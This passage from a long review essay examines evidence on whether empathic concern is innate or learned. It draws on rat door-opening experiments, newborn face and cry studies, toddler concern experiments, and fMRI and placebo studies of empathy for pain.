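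Sensitization does not explain everything either. Packheiser and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that had received shocks later froze when they heard another rat stop moving, but rats that had been kept from freezing during their own shocks did not. Both groups had been hurt, but only the first had learned to associate silence with pain. *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice* (2013) compared observers that had received shocks with observers that had gone through a different ordeal, a forced swim. The researchers concluded that sharing the particular experience is what matters.

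Some researchers still see an innate contribution. *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* (2021), a review, argues that rats recognise 22-kilohertz calls innately and are predisposed to learn that these calls signal danger. In one experiment it cites, rats remembered an association between these calls and shocks for longer than one between other sounds and shocks, and it was harder to extinguish.

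A predisposition like the rat's could make some associations hard to unlearn, even without gating. But the rats kept a fear of a particular sound, and nobody has shown that a response to the thought of another rat in trouble would be as hard to unlearn.

### Which trapped rats get help

Freezing doesn't help the rat in pain, but Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) studied something closer to helping in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*. They shut a male rat in a clear, slitted plastic tube and let another male loose in the surrounding arena. Only the free rat could open the tube's door. Each pair had a one-hour session on each of 12 days, and if the free rat had not opened the door after 40 minutes, the experimenters opened it halfway. They counted a rat as an "opener" if it opened the door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

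All the free rats came from a white strain, while the trapped rats came from either a white or a black-and-white strain. The researchers also varied which rats each free rat had lived with.

| Free rat's earlier companions | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| White | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Black-and-white | Black-and-white cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| White only | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
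| Black-and-white for about two weeks, then white | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Black-and-white from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

In the stranger groups, the free rat met a different trapped rat each day, so it was not learning to help one individual. Living with a single black-and-white rat was enough to make most white rats free others of that strain. This resembles a person who comes to care about a whole group after getting to know one member, but the rats could see, smell and hear each stranger they helped.

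The white rats that grew up with black-and-white foster families are the most informative. If rats had an inborn preference for helping their own strain, these rats should have freed white strangers, but only one did. That rat was the only one in its group that had been with another white pup after its eyes opened. The foster-reared rats were more anxious than the others, and the researchers had no comparison group of rats fostered within their own strain. But anxiety alone can't explain why they didn't free white strangers, since most of them freed black-and-white strangers.

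This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Millidge's theory, in which a response to one's own pain spreads to others according to how much they resemble oneself. A white rat's body is more like a white stranger's than a black-and-white stranger's. Millidge could reply that the relevant resemblance is in the brain's learned concepts, and that a rat raised among black-and-white rats may have formed its concept of a rat, including itself, from them.

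The results fit Byrnes's circuit somewhat better, because in his account experience helps determine whether another individual counts as a friend. Adult rats could still learn to include a new strain, so this learning doesn't end in infancy. The effect also lasted for at least a week after the black-and-white companion had gone, but a week is too short to show much about unlearning, and the rats still met black-and-white strangers every day of the test.

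Age may also matter. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (2024), a review of 80 studies, describes one in which adolescent rats released trapped rats faster and more consistently than adults did, and did not favour their own group. No other study in the review compared ages. Only four compared strains and three looked at familiarity, so conclusions about whom rats will help rest on few experiments.

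### Company, noise or concern

The free rats may have had other reasons to open the door, but they probably didn't do it mainly because they enjoyed the task, since the door was the same whichever rat was behind it.

The possibility that rats opened the door for company is harder to dismiss. Whenever a free rat opened the door, it gained a companion for the rest of the hour. A rat that has lived with black-and-white rats may simply prefer their company, which would produce the same pattern as in the table. Openers spent more time around the closed tube and fought less with the released rat, but this behavior fits a wish to play as well as a wish to help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues say that their earlier experiments ruled out social contact as the reason for opening. The 2014 experiment did not repeat that test with different strains, where a preference for familiar company would matter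 most.

The free rat may also have wanted to stop an unpleasant noise. The trapped rats' alarm calls can't easily explain the results, because they made a similar number on average whether or not the free rat knew their strain. However, a disk failure destroyed the recordings from the two groups in which white rats with white companions met white cagemates or strangers. A rat could also find the same call more upsetting when it comes from a familiar strain.

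Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that the free rat opens the door to end the trapped rat's distress. Even if they are right, the free rat's motive could be concern for the trapped rat or personal distress. Unlike some participants in Batson's experiment with Elaine, the free rat could not leave the arena, which was 50 centimetres square with the trapped rat in the middle. If the free rat found the situation unpleasant, opening the door was one of the few things it could do about it.

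One result suggests that helping does not simply follow arousal. Before they opened the door, free rats moved around more when the trapped rat was a cagemate than when it was a stranger from a familiar strain, but they were about equally likely to become openers. Movement is only a rough measure of arousal, but if arousal set the strength of the motive to help, as it does in Byrnes's circuit, we might expect rats to help cagemates more.

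### Suffering that an animal cannot perceive

In all the pup-call, alarm-call and door-opening experiments, the responding animal could perceive some sign of the one in distress. A recording removes the sight and smell of the distressed animal but leaves its cry. These experiments therefore don't test even the first grade of unseen suffering, in which one individual knows that an absent companion is in trouble.

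Keysers and Gazzola describe experiments that come closer, in which a rodent meets a companion that has just been through something stressful. The observer becomes more cautious even though it did not witness the event, but the companion is present, and its smell or behaviour may reveal what happened. In *Dominance status predicts social fear transmission in laboratory rats*, the longer a frightened rat had called, the more its observer froze the following day. The observer had learned something from the encounter, but perhaps only that it was in danger itself.

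The second and third grades, suffering described in words and suffering known as a number, need language. The fourth concerns creatures that offer nothing an innate detector could respond to, unlike the animals in these experiments. A black-and-white rat is still a rat, and a white-tailed fawn's call is similar to a mule deer fawn's, although the two are different species.

In an experiment on the first grade, experimenters could teach a rat that a light means its cagemate is trapped and that pressing a lever frees the cagemate. They would then move the cagemate to a distant room, where the rat could not see, hear or smell it, and keep the two apart after each release so that company was not the reward. If the rat kept pressing for months, and stopped when it learned that the cagemate was safe, its response would no longer depend on hearing a cry. If it gradually stopped pressing and started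 again after hearing the cagemate call, the response would still depend on the cry. The experimenters would also need a second group of rats for which the light had never signalled a trapped companion, because a rat may keep pressing a lever out of habit.

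## Studies of newborns and young children

Newborns provide the best human evidence on whether the detectors are innate, because they have had almost no time to learn what faces and cries mean. In toddlers, who have had time to learn, researchers can look for the age at which a child first responds to someone who shows no distress or isn't there.

### Faces at birth

Newborns tend to look more at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth than at the same blobs upside down. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review from 2024, cites evidence of a bias towards faces a few minutes after birth. The bias may begin even earlier, since Behrmann and Avidan write in *Face perception* that fetuses in the last third of pregnancy may turn their heads towards face-like patterns of light projected through the wall of the uterus.

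Babies might learn something from a few minutes of looking at faces. But newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show the same preference, so in those animals it can't come from experience with faces. *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, which tested chicks and human newborns with the same pictures, notes that such preferences extend beyond an animal's own species. This suggests a crude innate detector, as Byrnes supposes, rather than a detailed template of a human face.

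*Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a two-process theory proposed by the psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton. A mechanism outside the cortex, called Conspec, responds to the rough geometry of a face and makes the baby look at it. A second, in the cortex, called Conlearn, learns to recognise faces from what the baby looks at. In later versions of the theory, Conspec stays active throughout life. Byrnes's circuit has a similar design.

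Several findings suggest that newborns look at faces using a route outside the cortex. *Fast Detector/First Responder* argues that the newborn cortex is too immature to control where a baby looks, so deeper structures probably do. Behrmann and Avidan add that newborns prefer faces in the outer half of an eye's field of view, which is linked to regions below the cortex, but not in the inner half, which is linked to the cortex.

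The route also seems to persist in adults. In experiments that Behrmann and Avidan describe, adults saw two pictures in turn and judged whether they were the same. They did better with faces when both pictures went to the same eye than when each eye received one, although they couldn't tell which eye saw each picture. The same advantage appeared for three blobs arranged like a face, but not for cars, strings of letters or upside-down faces. Signals from the two eyes stay separate until they reach the first stages of the visual cortex, so the advantage must arise at or before that point.

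Other researchers think the cortex already has working face circuits at birth. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* cites recordings by Buiatti and colleagues, who found that face-like patterns activated areas of newborns' cortex that specialise in faces in adults. If those circuits are innate, Byrnes's assumption that the cortex starts out with almost no concepts needs an exception for faces. Behrmann and Avidan reply that the cortex may only be receiving signals from the detector below it.

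A general bias towards top-heavy patterns may partly explain why newborns prefer faces, but it can't be the whole explanation. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns also prefer geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half, and that by three months only faces attract them. Tortoises live alone and never meet their parents, so a detector for companions would be little use to them. Behrmann and Avidan suggest that a preference for the upper part of the view may first have helped animals to watch for predators overhead. But newborns also prefer open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one, which the general bias can't explain because all of these faces are equally top-heavy.

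Three blobs have no expression, so this research supports an innate detector for the presence of a person, as in Byrnes's circuit. It does not show that newborns react to sad or frightened faces, the reaction Blair's theory starts from.

### Newborns who cry when others cry

Reactive crying would be better evidence for an innate response to distress itself. *Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early experiments. Simner played recordings to three-day-old babies, who cried more at the cry of a baby their own age than at white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. Sagi and Hoffman (1976), Martin and Clark (1982) and Dondi and colleagues (1999) also found reactive crying in the first days of life.

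Across studies, researchers have compared how newborns respond to another newborn's cry, white noise, the cries of older infants and monkeys, and their own recorded cry, all at the same volume. Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019) report in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* that newborns generally start crying sooner when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear any of the other sounds.

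Heyes suggests that newborns learn reactive crying from their own cries. If they do, a recording of their own cry should upset them at least as much as a stranger's. But *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites Dondi's experiments as evidence that infants can tell the two apart, and the stranger's cry affects them more. Heyes could answer that a recording of a baby's cry doesn't sound much like what the baby hears inside its own head when it cries.

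Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017) argue in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?* that newborns may be responding to the acoustic features of a cry rather than to the distress it expresses. Martin and Clark's results make this plausible. Calm newborns cried much more when they heard another newborn cry than when they heard an older infant cry, although an older infant's cry expresses distress just as well and adults respond with empathy to both.

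Unpleasant sounds can upset people without expressing any emotion. In one study that Ruffman and colleagues cite, adults rated a knife scraping on a bottle at 8.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and a baby's cry at 5.9. But those ratings don't explain Martin and Clark's result very well. Adults generally disliked higher-frequency sounds more, and newborns' cries are lower in pitch than those of older infants. For unpleasantness to explain the result, newborns would have to dislike different sounds than adults do.

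An innate cry detector would respond to acoustic features, so it may not matter to the question of what is innate that newborns do the same. Ruffman's argument is a strong reason not to call reactive crying empathy, but newborns could still have a detector tuned to cries. The rival explanation is that babies simply dislike harsh noise. Their smaller response to white noise does not rule this out, because white noise lacks the harsh features of a cry. Monkey cries are a better control, although they are also distress calls.

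The length of the recordings is another problem. Some of the early studies played crying for four to six minutes, and babies often became upset only after two or three. A baby who cries after three minutes of loud wailing may be crying because the noise has gone on too long. In later studies with one-minute recordings, babies rarely became distressed.

### Crying against equally unpleasant noise

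Two more recent studies compared crying with noise that resembled it more closely. In 2019, Ruffman and colleagues showed one-minute videos to 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults. The videos were of an infant crying, laughing or babbling, or of a calm infant with white noise that rose and fell like the other sounds. Adults looked sadder during the crying than during anything else. The two-year-olds looked slightly sad during the crying, but no more so than during the noise. They looked happier when the infant laughed, so the videos could affect them.

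Vreden and colleagues tested 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months in rural Uganda, a Ugandan city and northeast England. Each baby sat on its mother's lap and heard a minute of crying and a minute of laughing, babbling or an artificial siren, in either order. The researchers edited the siren so its loudness varied in the same way as the crying. Coders rated the babies' distress from 0 to 3, and a thermal camera measured the temperature of the tip of the nose, which changes when a person is aroused.

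Babies scored 0.16 points higher on the distress scale when they heard crying than when they heard the siren, and their nose temperature changed by about 0.24 degrees more. The pattern was similar at all three sites. But laughter changed the babies' temperature about as much as crying did, so the temperature measure shows that human sounds aroused them, not that they shared the other baby's distress. The babies with the largest temperature changes were also not the ones who looked most upset.

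Unpleasant noise therefore doesn't fully explain why ten-month-olds respond to crying, although the extra response is small and the siren matched only the loudness pattern of a cry. By that age, babies have heard plenty of crying and seen what goes with it, so this study can't show whether the difference was there at birth. The case for an innate response to cries still depends mostly on the newborn experiments, and it is weaker than the case for faces.

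### Concern in the first year

A baby who cries because another baby is crying shows contagion or personal distress at most. Researchers identify concern by signs such as a sobered face, a sympathetic sound or a gesture towards the other person. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Caring babies* that a baby can feel concern only if it can keep its own arousal under control. Otherwise it becomes distressed for itself.

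Hoffman's stages place this kind of concern in the second year. Davidov and her colleagues argue in *Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013) that it starts earlier and doesn't require babies to be able to reflect on themselves. In *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011), 37 babies watched their mothers pretend to be hurt or upset and saw a video of another baby in distress. They already showed modest signs of concern before their first birthdays, and these increased gradually, but the babies rarely helped until their second year. *Early empathy development* found concern in nine-month-olds in Uganda and the UK, and a few of them tried to comfort the other person.

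These early signs of concern seem meaningful, because *Caring babies* found that babies who showed more of them did more to help people in distress when they were older. But researchers disagree about how strongly a worried face indicates concern. On one common scale, a fleeting furrow of the brow scores above the minimum, and two-year-olds averaged only 2.45 out of 4. Ruffman and colleagues point out that people also furrow their brows when they are confused.

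In all these studies, somebody was showing distress. Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues removed that cue almost entirely in *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* (2013). They showed ten-month-olds a cartoon in which one plain shape, such as a blue ball, chased another, such as a yellow cube, hit it seven times and then crushed it. The victim had no face and made no cry. An experimenter who didn't know which shape had been the victim then held out a real ball and a real cube. Of 20 babies, 16 reached for the victim. Of 20 others who had seen the shapes make the same movements without touching, only 9 reached for the shape that had made the victim's movements.

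The babies might only have wanted to avoid the attacker, so a second experiment added a red cylinder that took no part in the fight. Ten of 12 babies chose the victim over the cylinder, and ten of 12 others chose the cylinder over the attacker. The babies evidently had some preference for the victim as well as a dislike of the attacker. But reaching for a toy is different from comforting it, and Kanakogi and colleagues accept that the preference may not come from sympathy.

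In *Young infants are pro-victims, but it depends on the context*, Uzefovsky, Paz and Davidov report a related result with babies aged five to nine months. The babies preferred a character distressed after being physically harmed to a neutral one, but did not prefer a character distressed for no apparent reason. If the result is right, even babies this young take account of what happened to a character as well as its display of distress.

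Both studies depend on babies choosing between two characters, and an earlier finding based on this method failed to replicate in a large study. Experiments had suggested that babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it back down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* repeated the hill experiment in many laboratories and found evidence against the preference. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later or doesn't exist.

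The replication concerned helpers rather than victims, so it doesn't directly contradict Kanakogi. But groups of 12 or 20 babies at a single laboratory are small, and *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) reports that only some findings about infants hold up when many laboratories repeat them. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find a preference for helpers, using a different scene and measuring where babies looked, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. But Kanakogi's babies looked at the victim and the attacker for almost exactly the same time, and showed a preference only when they reached.

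### A victim who shows no emotion

*Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking and Its Relation to Prosocial Behavior* (Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that young children can feel concern without a distress cue. The study tested 32 children aged about 18 months and 32 aged about 25 months in a German city. Each child sat on a parent's lap facing a woman who spent 45 seconds admiring her own necklace. When she put it down, a second woman grabbed it, said in a mildly aggressive tone that she was going to take it, and put it on. In three similar scenes, the second woman took the first woman's belt, tore up a picture she had just drawn and broke a clay bird she had just made.

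Half the children saw these scenes. The other half saw the second woman do the same things, more neutrally, to a spare necklace or belt, a blank sheet of paper or an unused lump of clay. In both versions the first woman watched in silence for 15 seconds with a blank face. An independent coder checked 64 of these intervals and rated her expression as neutral in 62 and slightly positive in two.

Of the 32 children who saw a woman lose something, 13 gave her a concerned look, compared with 4 of the 32 in the neutral group. Later, she let go of a helium balloon and was openly sad when it floated to the ceiling, while the child had two balloons. Of the children who had seen her lose something earlier, 21 helped, comforted or shared with her, compared with 12 in the neutral group. Children who had looked concerned in more of the scenes also tended to do more for her, though the correlation was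 weak. The 18-month-olds did as well as the older children. In a pilot, 14-month-olds did not fully understand what was happening.

The second woman's aggressive tone may have upset some children, whatever they thought about the victim. Vaish and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting only concerned looks at the victim's face. The children's later helping is harder to explain by general upset, and the aversion to harmful acts that Blair describes would give them no reason to share a balloon. But the victim showed distress during the balloon test, so the test shows only that what the children had seen made them kinder to her when she was sad. It doesn't show that they would have helped her if she had stayed calm.

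The experiment is also a small test of unlearning. If the children's concern came from expecting the victim to look upset, each scene should have weakened that expectation, because she never did. With the learning rule from the first section and a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation would have fallen to about half its strength by the fourth scene. But between 16% and 19% of the children's looks at her were concerned in every scene, with no sign of a decline. Four scenes in a few minutes can't rule out slow unlearning, especially when so few children looked concerned at all. The result also fits the learning-rate gating in Byrnes's circuit.

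Vaish and colleagues think that the children took the victim's perspective, perhaps by imagining themselves in her place. They admit that experience may have helped. A toddler with brothers or sisters has probably seen one child snatch another's toy and heard the crying that followed, and could have learned to expect distress. The researchers doubt that any of the children had seen an adult tear up another adult's drawing, so they believe memory alone wasn't enough. But a child who has learned that snatching a toy causes distress may not need much imagination to expect the same when someone takes an adult's necklace.

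Either way, by 18 months some children respond to what has happened to a person and not only to how she looks. But the victim sat in front of them throughout, where a face detector could respond to her, so the experiment is more like Maria in Dan's kitchen than her sister's letter. The children had also just seen how much the victim liked the necklace.

One experiment that Ruffman and colleagues describe measured 25-month-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. Their pupils were larger when nobody helped than when somebody did, and it made no difference whether the child or another person helped. Ruffman and colleagues suggest that the children had learned to expect people to help, and were surprised or aroused when nobody did. If the children had mainly wanted adults to praise them for helping, it should have mattered who helped.

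### People who are absent or only described

A child usually has to learn about an absent person's suffering from words. Like Hoffman, the 2014 review *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that imagining an absent person's feelings can produce concern, but adds that this isn't enough unless people already care about the other person's welfare.

Children can answer some questions about how a story character feels from about the age of three. Vaish and colleagues suspect that the ability begins earlier, because these tasks also require a child to follow a made-up situation and put an answer into words. They doubt that toddlers could feel concern about an unfamiliar misfortune they had only heard about, such as an adult's failure to get a job. A toddler would have no similar experience to connect with the news, and would not see a sad face that could make up for that lack.

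Knowing that a character is sad doesn't necessarily make a child want to help. *The influence of empathic concern on prosocial behavior in children* comes closer to measuring motivation. After the researchers aroused empathy for one individual in five- and six-year-olds, the children were more generous to that individual when dividing resources. The researchers then tested three-year-olds, the youngest children who could manage the task, partly because younger children may separate concern from personal distress less clearly.

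Concern can therefore influence giving by the age of five or six. To show that concern for an absent person can do the same, an experiment would also have to keep the recipient out of sight, use no pictures or recordings of them, and vary only whether the child hears that they are in need. Children may share with an unseen child because it seems fair or because an adult is watching, so sharing alone isn't enough to show concern. On present evidence, children respond by 18 months to victims who show no emotion. They can probably respond to people they know only from a description at around three, when they can follow stories about feelings, but this response may take longer to affect what they give.

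Language seems to help children develop concern for others, though most of the evidence is correlational. Toddlers who show more concern learn words for emotions faster, even after researchers control for general language ability. *False-Belief Understanding and Language Ability* links preschoolers' understanding of emotions to their willingness to help others, partly through their language and partly through their understanding that people can have mistaken beliefs. Language could let children learn about absent people. But children who already care about others may also talk about feelings more and so learn the words sooner.

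The way adults treat a child may matter too. Neuroscience News' *Empathy Begins in Infancy* reports that 18-month-olds showed more concern when their caregivers had responded sensitively to their needs, and describes concern as learned rather than innate. The finding doesn't establish that, because parents pass on genes as well as habits, and a baby who is easy to comfort may bring out more sensitivity in its parents. *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?* (2025) argues that researchers should measure different kinds of parenting separately even when they go together. A generally warm mother may not be the fastest to respond to crying, and only responding quickly would regularly teach a baby that people try to end distress.

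## Brain measurements of seen and described suffering

If learning has extended the innate response from cries and faces to the idea of suffering, reading that a stranger is in pain should set off some of the same brain activity as seeing the stranger grimace. Researchers have looked for this overlap mainly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of which brain areas are active. Most have studied pain, because they can safely cause it in a volunteer and compare the volunteer's response with their response to someone else's pain.

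### A warning in words

Words alone can make people afraid for themselves. Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues at New York University told volunteers that they might get an electric shock when one colour appeared and that they were safe when another did. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), they report that the left amygdala responded more to the threatening colour than to the safe one. Volunteers with a stronger amygdala response also showed a larger rise in skin conductance, a sign of sweating. The experimenters had never paired the colour with a shock, so the volunteers knew of the danger only from what they had been told.

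The warning changed what the colour meant in the volunteers' world models, and this new belief was enough to trigger a bodily reaction much older than language. An innate detector can't explain the fear, because none responds to a particular colour as a sign of danger, and neither can conditioning, because no shock had followed. The researchers suggest that the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, passes the idea of danger to the amygdala. Byrnes needs a similar route to explain Dan's reaction to the letter about Maria, although Phelps's volunteers were afraid for themselves, not for somebody else.

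Reactions of this kind can also change as fast as beliefs do. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* describes experiments in which people learned from experience that one cue predicted a shock and another did not. The experimenters then told them that the cues had swapped. Their skin conductance, heart rate and pupil responses could switch to the new danger cue immediately. The learning rule from the first section can't produce such a sudden change, because it changes an expectation only a little after each experience. If concern works the same way, a reader could start to care about a famine after reading one sentence, and stop as soon as she read that the report was false.

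People can learn to fear something they have only imagined. In *Fear in the mind's eye*, the right anterior insula came to respond more to an imagined threat cue than to an imagined safe one, and the difference carried over when participants later saw the cues. The newspaper reader, however, needs learning to carry over in the other direction, from what she has seen to what she only thinks about.

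The amygdala's role is less certain. Visser, Bathelt and colleagues (2021), in *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat*, combined three experiments in which 98 people saw pictures of two faces and two houses. A shock sometimes followed one face and one house. The anterior insula and several other areas responded more to the pictures paired with shocks than to the others, but the amygdala did not. It did respond more to faces than to houses, so the scanner could detect its activity. Wen, Raio and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally and anatomically specific contributions of the human amygdala*, argue that only certain parts of the amygdala contribute, and only at certain times, which could explain why other researchers miss its role.

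Visser's participants learned from real shocks, so their results don't directly contradict Phelps's. The review *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* still lists the amygdala among the areas that respond to threats learned from instructions or from watching others. The rise in skin conductance shows that the warning affected the volunteers' bodies, whichever brain areas were responsible.

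### A signal that someone else is in pain

In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Singer and her colleagues tested whether a signal about another person's pain could have a similar effect. Volunteers in a scanner sometimes received a painful stimulus and sometimes saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. Both events activated the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Activity in these two areas was higher in volunteers who scored higher for empathy.

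Brain areas that process the physical sensation of pain responded only when the volunteers themselves were hurt. Singer and her colleagues concluded that people share how unpleasant another person's pain is, but not what it feels like in the body.

The volunteers had to understand the signal, and understanding it was enough to activate brain areas that also respond to one's own pain. This is close to the first grade of unseen suffering, in which someone we know is in trouble out of sight. But the loved one was in the room, and the volunteers could remember that person's face and voice, whereas we have no such memories of a stranger in a famine report.

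*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* divides the experiments that followed into two kinds. In cue-based tasks, participants see an abstract symbol that means somebody else is receiving a painful stimulus. In picture-based tasks, they see photographs or videos of pained faces or injured bodies. Claus Lamm, Jean Decety and Singer compared the two in a 2011 meta-analysis. According to *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, they found that pictures produced much more activity than symbols in somatosensory areas, which process touch and other bodily sensations.

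A picture can show exactly where someone is hurt, and the observer's own body may react to that detail. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* describes an experiment in which people watched a needle pierce someone's hand or foot while researchers stimulated the observers' brains with magnetic pulses. The pulses produced weaker responses in the observers' muscle that corresponded to the one being pierced, and the drop was related to how they rated the physical qualities of the other person's pain. A coloured arrow on a screen does not show where someone is hurt. This may not matter much for concern, since someone can want a stranger's pain to stop without knowing its exact location.

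### One pattern or two

The shared activity in the insula and cingulate may not be specific to pain. Timmers, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, point out that a similar network responds when people empathise with other unpleasant states. The overlap could therefore reflect arousal or general unpleasantness. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes a more radical objection that the brain has no shared representation of pain at all. Felt and observed pain might activate different neurons in the same area.

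A small example shows how an ordinary scan could miss this. Suppose an area has two blocks of tissue. Felt pain raises activity to 3 in the first block and 1 in the second, and observed pain does the opposite. The average is 2 in both cases, so the two kinds of pain seem to overlap completely. To tell them apart, researchers can give each block a weight, *w*, multiply it by the block's activity, *a*, and add up the results:

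score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

With weights of 1 and −1, felt pain scores 2 and observed pain scores −2.

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues applied this method to the whole brain in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016). In one session, 28 people felt three levels of painful heat on the forearm or foot. In another, they looked at photographs of injured hands and feet and imagined that the injuries were happening to them. The researchers used a pattern of weights from earlier research to measure felt pain, then created a new one for observed pain and tested it on people whose data they had left out when creating it.

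Each pattern distinguished strong from mild pain of its own kind in every participant, but neither did so reliably for the other kind. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated across the brain, and they were negatively correlated in the anterior insula and cingulate. The pattern for observed pain relied instead on the amygdala and on areas people use when thinking about others' thoughts and intentions.

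If Krishnan and colleagues are right, their result fits Batson's view of concern better than de Waal's. It also counts against Millidge's expectation that the brain represents one's own pain and other people's in similar ways. He could answer that the experiment looked for the patterns that best predicted each kind of pain, so it might have missed a weaker pattern common to both. Krishnan and colleagues accept that their method was not the most sensitive way to find one.

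Participants were also asked to rate how much pain they would feel if the pictured injury happened to them, so the pattern for observed pain may reflect their own imagined pain rather than a response to someone else's. In a smaller experiment, 15 people simply watched others being hurt. On average, the pattern again responded more to this than to the participants' own shocks, but it classified only 73% of participants correctly.

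Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, reached a different result with 238 people, who looked at pictures without having to imagine anything. The pictures showed limbs being hurt, faces in pain and, for comparison, limbs in harmless situations and neutral faces. A pattern of brain activity based on the limb pictures distinguished pained from neutral faces 69% of the time, and one based on the face pictures distinguished injured from unharmed limbs 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each pattern did better on its own kind of picture, with 96% for limbs and 88% for faces, so the two responses overlapped only in part.

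Zhou and colleagues then created a general pattern from both kinds of picture and tested it on other people who had felt painful heat. Unlike Krishnan's pattern for observed pain, it also tracked felt pain:

| Pattern | Stronger or weaker heat | Pictures of injured limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, felt pain | 100% | 32% (not reliably different from chance) |
| Krishnan and colleagues, observed pain | 64% (not reliably different from chance) | 100% |
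| Zhou and colleagues, general pattern | 94% | 95% |

General arousal doesn't fully explain this result. The pattern distinguished disturbing but painless pictures from neutral ones only 59% of the time, and a separate pattern for negative emotion did not predict how much the heat hurt.

The two teams' patterns for observed pain were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, although the neuroscientist Tor Wager worked on both studies. Zhou and colleagues think the different instructions may partly explain this, but the comparisons also differed. Krishnan's team built its pattern to separate worse injuries from milder ones, so the pattern could leave out anything common to all the injuries. Zhou's team built its pattern to separate injury from no injury, so it might have picked up a general alarm about bodily harm, which heat would also set off, without showing that observers felt anything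 like the other person's pain.

Singer still holds that people share emotions by activating the networks that process the same emotions in themselves, so the areas involved depend on the emotion and there is no single empathy network. Zhou's results support a limited version of this view for pain. They also suggest that the response isn't tied to facial expressions, since what the researchers learned from pained faces partly carried over to pictures of injured limbs. But both kinds of picture showed participants something painful.

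### Dulling one's own pain

Comparing brain patterns can't show whether people use their own pain system when they respond to someone else's pain. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tried to test this by reducing people's own pain. A doctor gave some volunteers a dummy pill, describing it as an expensive, highly effective painkiller. To strengthen their belief in the pill, the experimenters secretly gave them weaker shocks than they expected. The volunteers then lay in a scanner and either received shocks or believed that another person in the room was receiving them. The other person was working for the researchers and felt no shocks.

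The researchers excluded ten people on whom the pill had no clear effect, which left 49 who took it and 53 who did not. Those who took it rated their own shocks about 0.8 standard deviations less painful. They also rated the other person's shocks about 0.5 standard deviations less painful and about 0.4 less unpleasant to witness, even though they knew that the other person had taken no painkiller. The scans showed less activity, during their own shocks and the other person's, in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, which the 2011 meta-analysis had linked to empathy for pain.

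In a second experiment, 50 other volunteers took the dummy painkiller and then either naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, or another dummy pill. Naltrexone largely removed the dummy painkiller's effect on how volunteers rated their own pain and the other person's. Rütgen and colleagues conclude that empathy for pain may depend partly on the processes that produce one's own pain.

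A simpler explanation is that people judge others' pain by their own. Someone whose shocks feel mild may assume the other person's shocks are mild too, and so be less upset by them, without sharing any feeling. Rütgen and colleagues recognise this kind of bias but treat it as a sign that people simulate others' feelings. They also accept that naltrexone may have changed empathy only by changing how much the volunteers' own shocks hurt.

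The result may not be specific to pain either. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021) found in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* that a placebo painkiller also changed people's experience of unpleasant touch, although they argue that the opioid effect is specific to pain.

A newer experiment from the same laboratory tried to remove the effect of expectation. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, telling them that both pills would improve the brain scans. On naltrexone, participants rated their own shocks as less painful and found the other person's shocks less unpleasant to witness. Their ratings of how much the other person was hurting did not change significantly. The researchers had expected naltrexone to make participants' own pain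 worse and to increase their empathy.

The participants' own pain and their distress at someone else's pain therefore changed in the same direction, but opposite to the one the researchers had predicted. The effects were small, and naltrexone did not change how long participants could keep a hand in cold water. A technical fault left the researchers without usable scans. Braunstein and colleagues see the results as partial support for a shared opioid mechanism. They acknowledge that all the placebo studies of empathy come from their own laboratory and that no other has replicated them, although a study of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) found something similar.

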